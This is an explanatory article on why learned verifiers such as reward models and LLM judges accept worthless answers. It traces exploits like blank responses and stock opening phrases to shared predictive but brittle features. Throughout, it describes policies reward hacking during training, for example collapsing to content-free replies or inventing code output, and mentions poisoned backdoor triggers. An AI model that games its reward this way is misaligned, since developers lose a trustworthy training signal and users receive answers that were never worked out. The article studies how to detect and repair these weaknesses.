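# Predictive but brittle features as a common cause of different exploits of learned verifiers

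## What a predictive but brittle feature is, and what a learned verifier does

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether an answer is correct or good. Developers of language models use one when no answer key or test program can do the grading. It can rank candidate answers or, with larger consequences, supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model (the policy) writes answers and shifts towards whatever earned a high reward. Because a verifier is itself trained, it makes mistakes, and some of them are repeatable. An exploit is a wrong or worthless response that the verifier accepts or scores highly. Exploits that look alike on the surface form an exploit class.

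Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe two such classes. They gave language models a question, the reference answer and a response with no answer in it, and asked whether the response matched the reference. In the first class, the response was a single punctuation mark or a blank space. In the second, it was only a stock phrase like those that open worked solutions. Averaged across ten such responses and five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted the response 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates may not apply to current judges.

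General-Verifier, a model that its developers fine-tuned to check answers, accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and one particular opening phrase on 55.2%. It accepted no other blank or punctuation-only response, and no other opening phrase, on more than 8.3%. A human reader would see nothing in common between the two classes and would naturally guess that each exploits a separate fault, but the error rates differ more within each class than between the two responses that worked best. Those two may exploit a single weakness, meaning one property of the verifier that makes both work, or two separate weaknesses.

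How best to repair a verifier depends on whether different classes of exploit share a cause. A developer who has a set of exploits can patch the verifier to reject them, either with a rule or by further training. The alternative is feature removal, which stops the verdict from depending on the underlying property, whatever exploit uses it. Patching class by class is enough if each class has its own cause, but if many classes share a cause, each patch leaves it in place for the next exploit.

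### How developers train a verifier

A reward model is a learned verifier that gives a response a numerical score. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training fits the scores to their choices. In the standard recipe, which *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) sets out, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)). Here R is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the choices people made. Using any property that helps tell chosen responses from rejected ones raises it, whether that property is sound reasoning or a confident tone.

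An LLM judge is a language model used to grade answers, often with a yes or no. In the setting of Zhao and colleagues, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and its yes or no becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Some judges are general-purpose models given only a prompt, while others are trained further on graded examples, with grades that often come from another model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward built on a model's judgements inherits that model's blind spots. However, a judge does not always inherit the blind spots of the model that labelled its training data. One fine-tuned judge in the 2025 test was trained on 160,000 examples labelled by Qwen2.5-72B, and it accepted 1.1% of the empty responses, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%.

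A verifier can also be trained against an opponent. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes an algorithm for grade-school mathematics that trains small verifiers to predict whether a solution is correct. It alternates this with training "helpful" provers, which write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers, which write wrong solutions meant to pass. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead uses a solver to find the answer and a translator to write it up for checking. The translator is assigned the faithful or the sneaky role with equal probability. In the sneaky role it receives the true answer, so it does not have to solve the problem to make sure its own answer is wrong. The verifier still only classifies solutions as correct or incorrect, but its training data now includes wrong solutions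 written to fool it. A property that a sneaky prover can fake should therefore become less reliable as a sign of correctness in that data, at least for the tricks the prover has found.

These designs err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a mathematics benchmark. It also cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In another study it covers, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers, which write their verdict as text, in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative verifiers, which output a class or score directly, were robust to these patterns. The test sets differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the designs.

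### What a false positive costs in training

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. How much harm a given rate causes depends on what the false positives have in common. In the usual objective, as Wang and colleagues write it, the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting model. Reward from a false positive counts the same as reward from a correct answer.

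Suppose first that the verifier's errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. The expected reward is then FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·r*, as Gupta and Joshi set out, where FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the share of correct responses rejected, and r* is the true reward, 1 or 0. Common training algorithms compare each response with others to the same question, which cancels the constant term and leaves the true reward, scaled down. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, the signal has 0.7 of its full strength, and correct responses still earn more reward on average. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

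An exploit breaks the assumption, because the error depends on something in the response that a policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults of this kind in an otherwise exact checker of arithmetic sums and trained two small models against it. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and learning plateaued. When it accepted any response with a chosen keyword, the outcome depended on the word. A polite opening word left accuracy stuck at 64.3%, by Gupta and Joshi's account of the results. A word associated with programming took it from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write code-like text and invent the output in place of doing the arithmetic, rather than just adding the word to good solutions. Egashira and colleagues stress that such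 a collapse can follow even when the initial false-positive rate is very low.

The same thing can happen with a natural judge. Zhao and colleagues found their exploits when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and 94.26% of its responses to 5,000 new questions were the same opening phrase. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had supplied the reward, marked about 90% of these content-free replies correct.

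Many exploits never get that far. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) argues that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it, and defines a pattern's exposure as the product of the two rates. The rate at which the policy produces such patterns can be tiny. Of 174,760 responses from the untrained policy, 19 fell into any of 14 families of hacking pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training runs in which an exact verifier scored every output alongside a degraded one. Gaps that preserved the ranking of responses did no harm, and an LLM judge was among the verifiers with such gaps. For programmatic verifiers, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds two accounts in the literature, one that the policy merely inherits its hacking from the base model and another that reinforcement learning amplifies it. Whether an exploit works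 therefore depends on the verifier, but how much damage it does also depends on the policy.

### Useful features and robustly useful features

The idea that predictive features can make a model brittle comes from image classification. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier now mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label. Researchers had mostly treated them as aberrations caused by high-dimensional inputs or flukes in the training data.

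Their definitions need few ingredients. Let x be an input and y its label, either +1 or −1, and let the pairs (x, y) come from a distribution D. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that over D its average is 0 and the average of its square is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E is the average over D. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, so a feature is useful if this product is positive on average.

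For robustness, let Δ(x) be the set of allowed changes to x and δ one of those changes. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than 0, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

The term inf (infimum) denotes the worst case, in which an adversary chooses, for each input, the allowed change that pushes the feature furthest against the true label. The feature is robust if the average stays positive under these changes. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test by a clear margin but fails the second for every γ.

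The two tests can give very different results. In a made-up example, the inputs are exam answers, half of them correct, and f is +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. If 80% of the correct answers are long and 80% of the wrong ones are short, then E[y · f(x)] is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is strongly useful. But if an adversary can pad and trim the answers, it can make every wrong answer long and every correct one short, which lowers the worst-case average to −1.

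Ordinary training does not penalize a feature for being brittle. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features, and the training loss falls as that sum agrees better with the labels. The loss therefore depends on how useful the features are for predicting the labels, and their robustness matters only if the loss includes an adversary.

### The relabelling experiment

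Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain useful non-robust features by building a training set in which every image would look mislabelled to a person. They took an image, say of a dog, and picked a target class, say cat. They altered the image slightly until a standard classifier labelled it cat, then stored it with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on only these pairs and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

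They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible content of an image carries almost no information about its new label. With deterministic targets, every class maps to one fixed other class, so all dogs might be labeled as cats, and the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

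| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier scored far above the 10% or so that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and predict the label "cat" there. If the alterations had only exploited a quirk of the classifier used to make them, the new classifier would have learned a pattern that is absent from ordinary photographs, and it would have scored near chance on them.

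Accuracy was lower with deterministic targets than with random ones, but the deterministic result is stronger evidence. With random targets, an alteration might add a faint but robust trace of the target class, and Gabriel Goh, in a published comment on the paper, found that such leakage does raise accuracy slightly. With deterministic targets, a classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn to label dogs as cats and would fail the test. The trained classifier still scored 43.7%, which means that it relied a good deal on non-robust features.

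Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled set, and the original classifier's adversarial images more often fooled the architectures that learned more from it. One would expect this if separately trained models pick up the same brittle patterns from the same kind of data. The experiment does not rule out other causes, and the paper cites adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that use no predictive feature.

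### From images to verdicts

For a verifier, the input x is a question, a response and, if there is one, a reference answer. The label y is whether the response is correct. The allowed changes are edits to the response that don't change whether it is correct. A non-robust feature is then a property that predicts correctness in the data but that such edits can add or remove.

Unlike with images, the allowed changes to a response are not defined by their size. Changing one digit of a final answer can change whether it is correct, while rewriting every sentence may not. Replacing a wrong solution with a blank is a large change, but the response is still wrong.

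An investigator must choose how wide a set of edits to allow. The widest set lets a wrong response turn into any other wrong response to the same question, and a correct one into any other correct one. If half the responses are correct, the worst-case average for that question is then half the difference between the lowest value of f among correct responses and the highest value among wrong ones. This is positive only if f is higher for every correct response than for every wrong one. With this set, only a perfect test of correctness is robust, so the definition no longer separates fragile properties from merely imperfect ones. To learn anything, the investigator has to specify a narrower set, such as rewording, or padding that does not change the final answer.

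*Preference Instability in Reward Models* takes this step for reward models. It calls a model unstable on a pair of responses if an edit reverses the model's ranking without changing the responses' substance or how people would rank them. The edits are paraphrases, added phrases that praise or caution against the response, and backdoor triggers, which are tokens that an attacker has tied to reversed preferences by poisoning the training data. (It is debatable whether adding a warning that a response may be misleading preserves its substance.) The paper attributes the flips to "unstable features", which it describes, citing Ilyas and colleagues, as predictive yet brittle. Its formal definition covers only brittleness. An internal dimension counts as unstable if the edit sufficiently changes the absolute value of the gap between the two responses along that dimension, so a dimension on which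 responses differ could qualify even if it doesn't favour the better one. The paper therefore assumes that the features predict preference, which is the kind of assumption the relabelling experiment is designed to test.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, provide more direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy was trained against one of these models, and rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward. Rephrasing a proof does not change whether it is valid, so a large part of the gain depended on wording.

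A feature is predictive only relative to some distribution D, and D is harder to identify for a prompted LLM judge than for an image classifier. For a reward model, D is the set of comparisons, and for a fine-tuned judge, it is the graded examples. But a general-purpose model given a grading prompt may have been trained on few graded answers in that format, and its behavior comes from a huge body of text that outsiders cannot inspect. A feature may have been predictive somewhere in that text but be useless for the grading task. Similarly, a backdoor trigger predicts the label in the poisoned data but not in clean data.

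"Non-robust" is also easy to confuse with "spurious". A spurious feature correlates with correctness in the training data but isn't part of what makes an answer correct. The length of an exam answer is both spurious and non-robust. The difficulty of the question is spurious but robust, because easy questions get more correct answers but no edit to the response makes a question easier. Literal agreement with the reference answer is closer to being non-robust but not spurious. Correctness consists in matching the reference, but writing 0.5 for 1/2 breaks the literal match and usually causes a false negative. A feature is both spurious and non-robust when it is incidental to correctness and the writer of the response controls it. Most exploits should involve features of this kind, because a policy can use them to get the reward without solving the problem.

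### The common-root hypothesis and its rivals

The common-root hypothesis is that many exploits that look different work through the same few non-robust features. As an invented example, suppose that nearly every wrong response in a judge's training data states a wrong final answer. The absence of any conflict with the reference answer then predicts correctness well. A blank response has this feature, and so does an opening phrase with nothing after it. One feature would therefore produce both kinds of exploit, though it would be hard to guess from the strings themselves. Zhao and colleagues did not test for such a feature, and they leave the mechanism to later work.

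One rival explanation is that exploits do have causes in the data, but each class of exploit has its own. The verifier would accept punctuation for one reason and opening phrases for another. Removing the feature behind one class would then leave the false-positive rate of the other unchanged, whereas if the two classes shared a cause, both rates should fall.

The other rival explanation is that the exploits are bugs, meaning blind spots of one trained model that reflect no predictive pattern in its data. A bug should tend to disappear or move when a developer retrains the verifier from scratch, and it should seldom carry over to a verifier with a different training history. The two classes from 2025 fit this explanation badly, since the same ten responses fooled models from several developers. Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that nine frontier judges, because their errors overlap, carry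 about as much information as two independent votes. But shared errors are weaker evidence than they look, because judges that learned from overlapping text, or from each other's outputs, could share a blind spot that reflects no predictive pattern. Each explanation can also be right about part of a set of exploits, with some resting on a common feature and others on bugs.

The common-root hypothesis resembles the Proxy Compression Hypothesis of Wang and colleagues. They argue that any reward compresses a rich human objective into a simple signal, so that very different responses get the same score, and that strong optimisation drives a policy towards the responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Under this account, separate hacks are "just instances of a general strategy" that the policy uses to find weaknesses. Their hypothesis doesn't predict how many weaknesses there are, so it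 would fit a verifier with a hundred unrelated ones as well as a verifier with two.

Different exploits can also share a cause that isn't a brittle feature. Zhao and colleagues guess that their largest judges may have done so badly because they solved the question themselves and compared the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Every class of exploit would then succeed for the same reason, and nothing in the response would affect the verdict. Some of their evidence fits this guess. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to 0.0%, for punctuation and opening phrases alike. But on a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. With the question included, the same judge accepted a blank response 17.9% of the time and one of the opening phrases 90.9% of the time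 on problems from the AIME, an advanced mathematics competition. A judge that ignored the response would have accepted both at the same rate, so self-solving can be at most part of the explanation.

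## How one feature can produce many different exploits

An invented example shows how a single brittle feature can let many different-looking responses pass, and what effect repairs have in that case. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe a real verifier.

### One cue and one check

Suppose that half the answers in a verifier's training data are correct, and that the verifier can detect two things about an answer. One is a surface cue, such as the absence of any visible conflict with the reference answer. The cue appears in 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The other is whether the working passes a real check, as it does for 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Among correct answers, and also among wrong ones, those with the cue are no more likely to pass the check than those without it.

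The weight of each observation is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how common it is among correct answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. Having the cue is worth ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and lacking it is worth −2.20. Passing the check is worth ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and failing it −1.39. Because the cue and the check are independent given correctness, their log-odds add. Half the answers are correct, so the sum starts at zero, and the most accurate verifier accepts an answer when the total is positive. (The totals below are rounded after adding.)

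| Cue | Check | Total log-odds | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | +3.58 | 72% | 2% | Accept |
| Present | Failed | +0.81 | 18% | 8% | Accept |
| Absent | Passed | −0.81 | 8% | 18% | Reject |
| Absent | Failed | −3.58 | 2% | 72% | Reject |

The verdict follows the cue in every row. The check makes the verifier more or less confident but never changes its decision.

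Ordinary training would arrive at the same rule. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a model of this kind, with one core feature and any number of shortcuts that are independent given the label. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes each feature contribute exactly its log-odds. No other rule based on these two observations would be more accurate on this data, so a verifier that depends on the cue is not badly trained.

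### Four versions of the verifier

Now suppose a policy learns to add the cue to every wrong answer. The correct answers don't change, and 20% of the wrong ones still pass the check.

The unrepaired verifier accepts any answer that has the cue. On ordinary data it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Under attack it still accepts 90% of correct answers but rejects no wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to (90 + 0)/2 = 45%.

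A verifier that ignores the cue relies on the check instead. It accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80% whether or not the policy adds the cue.

A developer could instead weaken the correlation by adding the cue to wrong training answers until 30% of them have it, and then retraining. Having the cue then adds only ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 to an answer's score, and lacking it adds ln(0.10/0.70) = −1.95. An answer with the cue that fails the check scores −0.29, and one without the cue that passes the check scores −0.56. The verifier rejects both and accepts only answers that have the cue and pass the check. On ordinary data, it accepts 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is (72 + 98)/2 = 85%. Under attack, it accepts the 20% of wrong answers that pass the check, and its accuracy is (72 + 80)/2 = 76%.

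The last option leaves the verifier unchanged and adds a rule against one surface form of the cue, such as a blank response. If one ordinary answer in a thousand is blank, the rule changes accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, leaving it at about 90%. But if the policy switches to a stock opening phrase, its wrong answers contain the cue again and accuracy returns to 45%.

| Verifier | Accuracy, ordinary data | Accuracy, every wrong answer has the cue | False-positive rate, ordinary data | False-positive rate, every wrong answer has the cue |
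|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 90% | 45% | 10% | 100% |
| Cue ignored | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation weakened | 85% | 76% | 2% | 20% |
| One form blocked | About 90% | 45% | About 10% | 100% |

Suppose ten surface forms, such as a blank, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase, produce the cue. A person sorting exploits by appearance would count ten classes, though the verifier has only one weakness. Blocking nine of the forms would still leave the tenth with a false-positive rate of 100%.

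Accuracy on ordinary data does not reveal this weakness. A developer who chose among the four verifiers by held-out accuracy would pick one of the two that fail worst under attack. In an extreme case, Alavi trained a real network to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added marks, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network was right on 99.2% of ordinary test pictures and 0.0% of pictures with the worst combination of marks, although the animals alone were enough for about 73% accuracy.

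### When a patch becomes removal

Training on known exploits can be a patch or can remove the feature, depending on how much it changes the correlation. Let q be the share of wrong training answers that have the cue. The verifier rejects an answer that has the cue but fails the check once the cue's weight, ln(0.90/q), is below 1.39, which happens when q is above 22.5%. If 500 of the 5,000 wrong answers in a training set already have the cue, the developer would have to add it to more than 625 others. Adding it to only 50 raises q to 11% and leaves the cue's weight at 2.10, so every exploit that uses the cue still works.

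When q is between 22.5% and 60%, the verifier accepts only answers that have the cue and pass the check, so adding the cue still gets a wrong answer accepted if it happens to pass the check. Above 60%, the verdict depends on the check alone. A reward model would keep scoring answers with the cue higher until q reached 90%, where the cue is equally common in correct and wrong answers. Above 90%, the cue would lower an answer's score.

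The calculation also assumes that the verifier can detect the cue but not the form of response that produces it. A large language model can easily recognise a blank response. If all the added examples are blank, the model can learn to reject blank responses without changing the cue's weight for other responses, in which case even 700 examples would fix only the blank-response exploit.

### Why removal costs accuracy

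Ignoring the cue lowers accuracy on ordinary data by ten points because the cue was informative. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on a, the share of wrong answers that have a faked cue. The unrepaired verifier's accuracy is 90 − 45a percent, the weakened one's is 85 − 9a percent, and the one that ignores the cue stays at 80 percent. The unrepaired verifier is therefore the most accurate when a is below about 14%, the weakened one when a is between about 14% and 56%, and the one that ignores the cue when a is higher. If a verifier grades answers from people who do not know about the cue, a may be low. In reinforcement learning, a policy that has found the cue pushes a towards 100%.

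In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this kind of trade-off can be unavoidable. In their constructed task, one robust feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. Their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, but an adversary can reverse all of these correlations with small changes to the input. Any classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on ordinary data then has accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack. More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

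Removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a small example in which the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it gives no information about the effect of z₂. Without the spurious feature, the fit with the smallest weights predicts 2z₁. With it, the fit predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is near 2, this is closer to the truth, because the spurious feature makes up for the missing data on z₂. For a verifier, this would mean that removing a feature might do the most damage on kinds of answer that are rare in its training set, where the damage would hardly change ordinary test accuracy.

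Sometimes a verifier can ignore a predictive but brittle cue without losing accuracy. If the check in the invented example were right 95% of the time, its weight would be 2.94 and it would outweigh the cue in every verdict, so ignoring the cue would not change the verdicts. Ilyas and colleagues describe tasks in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds one that is accurate and brittle. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy from a reward model designed to ignore attributes such as length and sycophancy. How much accuracy a verifier loses depends on how good its other evidence is and whether training makes use of that evidence.

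### Ten forms with ten causes

The same ten exploit classes could have ten separate causes. Suppose the verifier detects ten properties instead of one cue. Each occurs in 9% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and no answer has more than one. Each property has a weight of ln(0.09/0.01) = 2.20, and having none of them has a weight of ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. These are the same weights as before, so the verifier again scores 90% on ordinary data and 45% when every wrong answer has one of the properties. We therefore can't use these scores to distinguish one cause from ten.

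When all ten forms had a single cause, removing one feature raised accuracy under attack to 80%, whichever form the policy used. Removing nine features is not enough when there are ten causes, because the verifier still accepts any answer with the tenth property and follows the check otherwise. It accepts 9% + 0.8 × 91% = 82% of correct answers, but if the policy gives every wrong answer the tenth property, the verifier rejects none of them and its accuracy is 41%. Patching by training also takes more planning, because the developer would have to add each property separately to more than 62 of the 5,000 wrong answers, and 700 extra examples of one form would do nothing about the other nine.

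Separate features can also interact, so that removing one makes another easier to exploit. Suppose the original example had a second cue as informative as the check. A wrong answer that fails the check (−1.39), fakes the first cue (+2.20) and lacks the second (−1.39) would total −0.58, and the verifier would reject it. If the developer removed the second cue, the total would rise to +0.81 and the same answer would pass. Alavi observed this effect in a version of the cat-and-dog experiment with eight marks. Training the network to ignore four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only marks among the other four pointed to the wrong animal, because the ignored marks had been helping to offset the misleading ones. In Alavi's linear model, removing a shortcut cannot lower worst-case accuracy, but it can lower accuracy against a particular exploit.

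However, a developer may not have to remove every separate feature. In the same model, the verifier is safe against every combination of faked cues once the core check outweighs the sum of the remaining cues. For example, a check worth 1.39 would outweigh remaining cues worth 0.5 and 0.6.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about three kinds of observation.

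| Observation | One shared feature | A separate feature for each class | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits tried on another verifier trained on similar data | All classes tend to work or fail together | Many classes work, but the verifier may resist one and accept another | Few work |
| Training on one class, testing on another | The false-positive rate can fall on both | It falls only on the class used in training | It falls only on the class used in training |
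| What a policy finds after a patch | Another form of the same feature | An exploit of a different feature | An unrelated blind spot |

Testing whether an exploit transfers between verifiers mainly helps distinguish exploits of predictive features from exploits of bugs. An exploit of the weakly predictive features in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed should work on every classifier trained on independent samples of the same data. Nakkiran's adversarial examples do not transfer, and they use no predictive feature.

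The evidence suggests that learned verifiers share some errors and that other errors are specific to each model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data can give very different rewards once a policy trains against them, which suggests errors specific to each model. But combining reward models did not eliminate reward hacking, because all of them shared some error patterns. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school mathematics against a group of evaluators. As with a single evaluator, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. The policy seems to have found strategies that worked across the group.

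Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why averaging does so little against a shared weakness. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). With ten judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55σ², about what two independent judges would give. Disagreement between the judges reveals only the part of the error they don't share, so identifying the shared part requires an outside measure of quality. A shared error could come from one feature or from several that every judge learned. To tell which, an investigator has to compare how well each class of exploit works across many verifiers.

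Training the verifier on one class of exploit and testing it on another is more direct, but a drop in the false-positive rate is more informative than no drop. If the rate falls on a class that was absent from training, a shared feature is a good explanation, provided the verifier still accepts correct answers as often as before. If it accepts fewer of them, it may have become stricter about everything. If the false-positive rate doesn't fall, the classes may still share a feature, because the verifier may have learned a narrow exception for the form it was trained on.

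All three explanations predict that a policy will find a new exploit after a patch. They differ on whether the new exploit stops working when the developer removes the feature behind the old one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, for example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty. Length and confidence therefore look like two separate features that raise the score, although the penalty offset the reward model's preference for length without removing it.

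Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, offer a closer analogy to the shared-feature case. They trained a policy in simulated institutions with written rules and added a rule each time it found a loophole. The patches often closed only the shallow version of an exploit and left the underlying mechanism in place. Rules written in plain language are not features of a trained model, so this shows only that the pattern is possible. Also, if a policy finds no exploit after a repair, that is weak evidence that the shared feature is gone, because the policy may rarely write the remaining forms of the exploit.

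## Testing whether an exploit uses a predictive feature

An exploit uses a predictive feature if some property of the response, or cue, correlates with correctness in the verifier's training data and also gets the exploit accepted. An investigator who can name the cue can test both conditions directly. The correlation test compares how often the cue appears in correct and wrong training examples, and the editing test changes only the cue to see whether the verdict changes. When nobody can name the cue, there are two indirect tests. The transfer test tries the exploit on models retrained from other random starting weights. The relabelling test trains a new model on exploits with changed labels and checks whether that model learns anything about ordinary data. Most of the evidence on the indirect tests comes from image classifiers.

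### Counting the cue in the training data

A convenient measure is the odds ratio, the odds that a response with the cue is correct divided by the odds that a response without it is correct. In the invented example, where 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones had the cue, the odds are 9 to 1 with the cue and 1 to 9 without it, so the ratio is 81. A ratio of 1 means the cue carries no information about correctness.

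An investigator who tries enough candidate cues will find some that correlate with the label by chance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) guards against this in text classifiers. A language model that does not see the labels proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then tests each pattern on part of the data, corrects for the number of patterns tried, and keeps those whose association with a label also appears in the rest of the data. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the method recovered known quirks, such as negation in the second sentence of contradictory pairs.

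Ravuru and Srivastava also ran this step on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses for evaluating reward models. Apologetic refusals predicted the label among its safety questions, with an odds ratio of 161. So did a didactic opening phrase among the mathematics questions and certain formatting marks among the factual ones. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. Some of the predictive patterns closely resemble the cues that exploits seem to use. However, RewardBench2 is a test set, not the training data for a particular verifier, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model relies on the patterns. Zhao and colleagues report no such count for the judges they fooled. A developer who has the training data could easily make one. Without that count, the claim that a verifier's exploits use predictive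 features rests on indirect evidence.

A trained model doesn't necessarily use a cue that has a high odds ratio. In MNLI, the combination of an absolute word such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither of the two classifiers that Ravuru and Srivastava trained relied on it.

### Editing only the cue

To find out which patterns a classifier relies on, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. They counted a pattern as used if the edits lowered the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. BERT, a small language model they trained on MNLI, used nine of the ten strongest patterns.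 RoBERTa, a similar model they trained on the same data, used six. If verifiers behave in the same way, two verifiers trained on identical data could have different exploits, even though every exploit used a predictive feature.

It is hard to change only the cue. In an audit of 100 edits that had passed both checks, six had changed the correct label. Some edits also removed several patterns at once, so the change in probability is only an upper bound on the effect of each. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that non-robust features in images respond to small patterns that are typically entangled with larger ones that people can interpret, rather than to separate artefacts. If text is similar, an edit that removes a confident tone may also remove part of the argument. An investigator can partly control for this with a second set of edits of about the same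 size that leave the cue in place.

The test should also run in both directions. Removing the cue from an exploit should make the verifier reject it, and adding the cue to ordinary wrong responses should make the verifier accept more of them. A blank response has nothing to remove, so only the second direction can be tested.

The editing test shows that the verdict depends on the cue, but not why. A verifier's verdict could change when a rare word is added, even if that word never correlated with correctness in the training data. Showing directly that an exploit uses a predictive feature therefore requires both the correlation test and the editing test.

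### Trying the exploit on retrained models

An exploit of a feature in the data should often work on a retrained model, while an exploit of a bug should usually fail.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that image classifiers have many bugs of this kind. He altered CIFAR-10 images so that they fooled one network but not an ensemble of ten others trained in the same way. He then tested the images on a newly trained network that he had not used to make them. The last column of the table gives the result of the relabelling test, which the next subsection discusses further.

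| Adversarial examples | Fool the original network | Fool a fresh network | Ordinary accuracy of a network trained on them after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Both methods fool the original network almost every time, so an investigator can't identify the kind of weakness from its error rate alone. Nakkiran concluded that the kind one finds depends on how one looks for adversarial examples. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, only that fixing bugs cannot be enough as long as some do.

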